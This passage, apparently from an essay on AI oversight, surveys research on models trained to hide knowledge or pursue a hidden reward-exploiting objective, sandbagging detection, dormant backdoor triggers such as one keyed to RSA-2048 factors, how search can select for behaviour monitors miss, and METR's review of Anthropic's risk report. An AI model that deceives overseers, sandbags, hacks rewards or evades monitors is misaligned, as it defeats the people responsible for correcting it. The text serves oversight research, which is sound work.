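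Text inversion resembles the human simulator in the vault, which reports what a person who saw the video would believe. An oracle that works this way will do well when the text reveals the answer, and will fail if the model has knowledge that the text does not reveal. Its standard training partly encourages text inversion, because one task is to predict the words before or after a set of activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* partly reduces the problems by using better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, and text written by the model under study. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better general training task, which nobody has yet found.

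In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to act on a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it. One model writes replies that make sense only if it knows the user is a woman, but when asked, it says it doesn't know. An AI auditor then tries to guess the secret using various techniques, many of which beat simple baselines. The best technique in most of the tests was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model complete it, which requires no access to the model's activations.

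An overseer should not assume that access to a model's internals always helps most, and should also question the model cleverly. But clever questioning works by drawing out something the model already has words for, so it is much less likely to reveal a fact that the model has never put into words.

### A hidden objective and four teams of auditors

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model to have a hidden goal. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, first taught the model about supposed flaws in the reward models that score AI systems during training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim of doing whatever a reward model would score highly.

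Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team failed to find it, and could only use the model as an ordinary customer would. The experiment is therefore encouraging for designs that give an overseer more than the model's answers.

One successful method was to search the training data, which included documents that described the flaws. A search that learns by trial and error leaves no such documents. AlphaZero's records contain millions of games but no written advice to provoke a pawn before giving up the queen. The auditors would have had a harder task if their model had discovered flaws in its reward model by itself.

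### From one secret to everything a model knows

Planted secrets make good tests because the researchers know the right answer and can score the tools against it. But these tests cover only facts the researchers already know, so they can't show that an overseer is universal. To be universal, an overseer has to dominate the model under every reasonable ascription, and missing one relevant fact is enough to fail.

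Suppose a tool recovers any given secret 90% of the time, and a model knows 100 separate facts that would each change the overseer's judgement. If the tool's successes are independent, it recovers all 100 with probability

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

or about one chance in 38,000. To have a 90% chance of recovering them all, it would need to succeed about 99.9% of the time on each one. None of the experiments tests for anything like this, since there was usually one secret to find and the auditors had good reason to think it existed.

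A tool's success rate on secrets chosen by researchers overstates how well it would do if a search chose which facts matter. When an agent defending a computer network tries thousands of ways to silence the alarms, it keeps the ones its overseer doesn't notice. A tool that finds nine out of ten of the researchers' secrets might find almost none of the secrets that survive this selection. Researchers could test this by repeatedly training a model against the tool and measuring what the tool still misses.

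A planted secret, such as "tree" or "woman", is also something a researcher could already write down in English. This makes it a poor test of the bridging problem, where a model may reason in terms that have no obvious English translation. The AlphaZero study comes closer, but the researchers did not know the right description and so could not score their own. An ideal experiment would have both a strange concept and a reliable way to check descriptions of it.

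The results still matter despite these limits, because there is little reason to trust a tool to find secrets nobody knows about if it can't find one that someone planted. Finding a planted secret is a necessary test, but how strongly passing it supports universality depends on how much harder the remaining facts are to find.

### Oversight assistants

One way to look for more than a single secret is to use far more computing power. *Foundation Models for Oversight*, from the research organisation Transluce, proposes an AI assistant that would learn about another model from an enormous number of experiments on it. In a September talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, Transluce co-founder Jacob Steinhardt (2026) also described assistants that study other AI systems and report in terms people can act on.

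The proposal turns each question about a model into a short computer program. To find where a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does worse than it could, the program takes a description of a type of task and generates 20 examples. It gives the model each example twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another AI scores the skill of every answer from 0 to 10. If the average score is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports sandbagging.

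Running the program shows whether the model sandbags on one type of task, but the overseer wants a list of the types of task on which it sandbags. Transluce would therefore train the assistant on records of such programs with the results reordered. The assistant might first see that the gap exceeded 1.5 points and then have to predict the type of task. After enough examples, someone could give it the result they are worried about and ask what would produce it.

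A similar program reports a hidden goal if the model's replies advance a certain goal more than 60% of the time and the model denies pursuing it more than 60% of the time. The assistant then has to suggest goals and situations that meet these conditions. Other programs could alter the model's activations or give it extra training and record what changes.

The main advantage is that nobody has to label the training data, because running a program provides the right answer. Transluce is aiming for about 100,000 programs, many of them based on experiments described in research papers, with about 10,000 inputs for each. That would produce a billion records and roughly a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to train a model with tens of billions of parameters. The plan begins with about 10,000 records and much smaller models to test whether the method works.

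Transluce calls its training task, predicting the results of programs, plausibly "universal", meaning that it could be as general a way to learn oversight as predicting the next word is to learn language. This depends on the hypothesis that any well-defined question about overseeing a model can be written as such a program. Christiano uses "universal" in a different sense.

The two ideas are still related, because a program that decides when a model has a hidden goal works much like an ascription. Ascription universality requires an overseer to satisfy every reasonable ascription, including those that no researcher has thought of, so an assistant that learned from 100,000 programs would have to generalise to all the others. The proposal offers scaling as a reason to hope for this, but does not guarantee it.

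The assistant's answers also differ in how easy they are to check. If it reports that a model sandbags on a certain type of programming task, a person can run the program and see. There is no comparable test for a report that the model has no hidden goal, because the search may have missed the situation that would reveal the goal, or the AI that judges the replies may not have recognised it. An overseer that sets rewards relies on this second kind of answer whenever it treats an action as safe.

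The search could miss the dormant trigger. A model that behaves badly only when given the factors of RSA-2048 will behave well in all billion experiments, because no program can supply those factors. An experiment that changes the model's activations might set off the bad behaviour without the factors, but only if someone, or the assistant, finds the right change.

Developers would also have to decide whether to train models against the assistant. If they do, training may favour whatever the assistant fails to detect, just as the filter in HCH may select for ideas that get past it. They could preserve the assistant's value as a test by using it only to audit finished models, but they would still need another source of trustworthy rewards for training.

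### What an outside reviewer concluded

Developers already have to judge whether their models hide anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed. It also argues that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in a way that affects their behaviour in general without Anthropic knowing.

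Anthropic gives several reasons for this second claim, including its experience with earlier models, its own tests of how well aligned the current ones are, and its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. It considers the last of these, by itself, enough to make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". It also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes.

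METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI risks, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Barnes and Christiano had previously reported the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate.

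They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

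The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

A universal overseer would allow a different kind of argument, that its users could trust a model because they knew what it knew, even if it were capable of great harm. The argument from limited capabilities provides little information about what the models know, and it weakens as they improve. METR had much more access to non-public information for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again found that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models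 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
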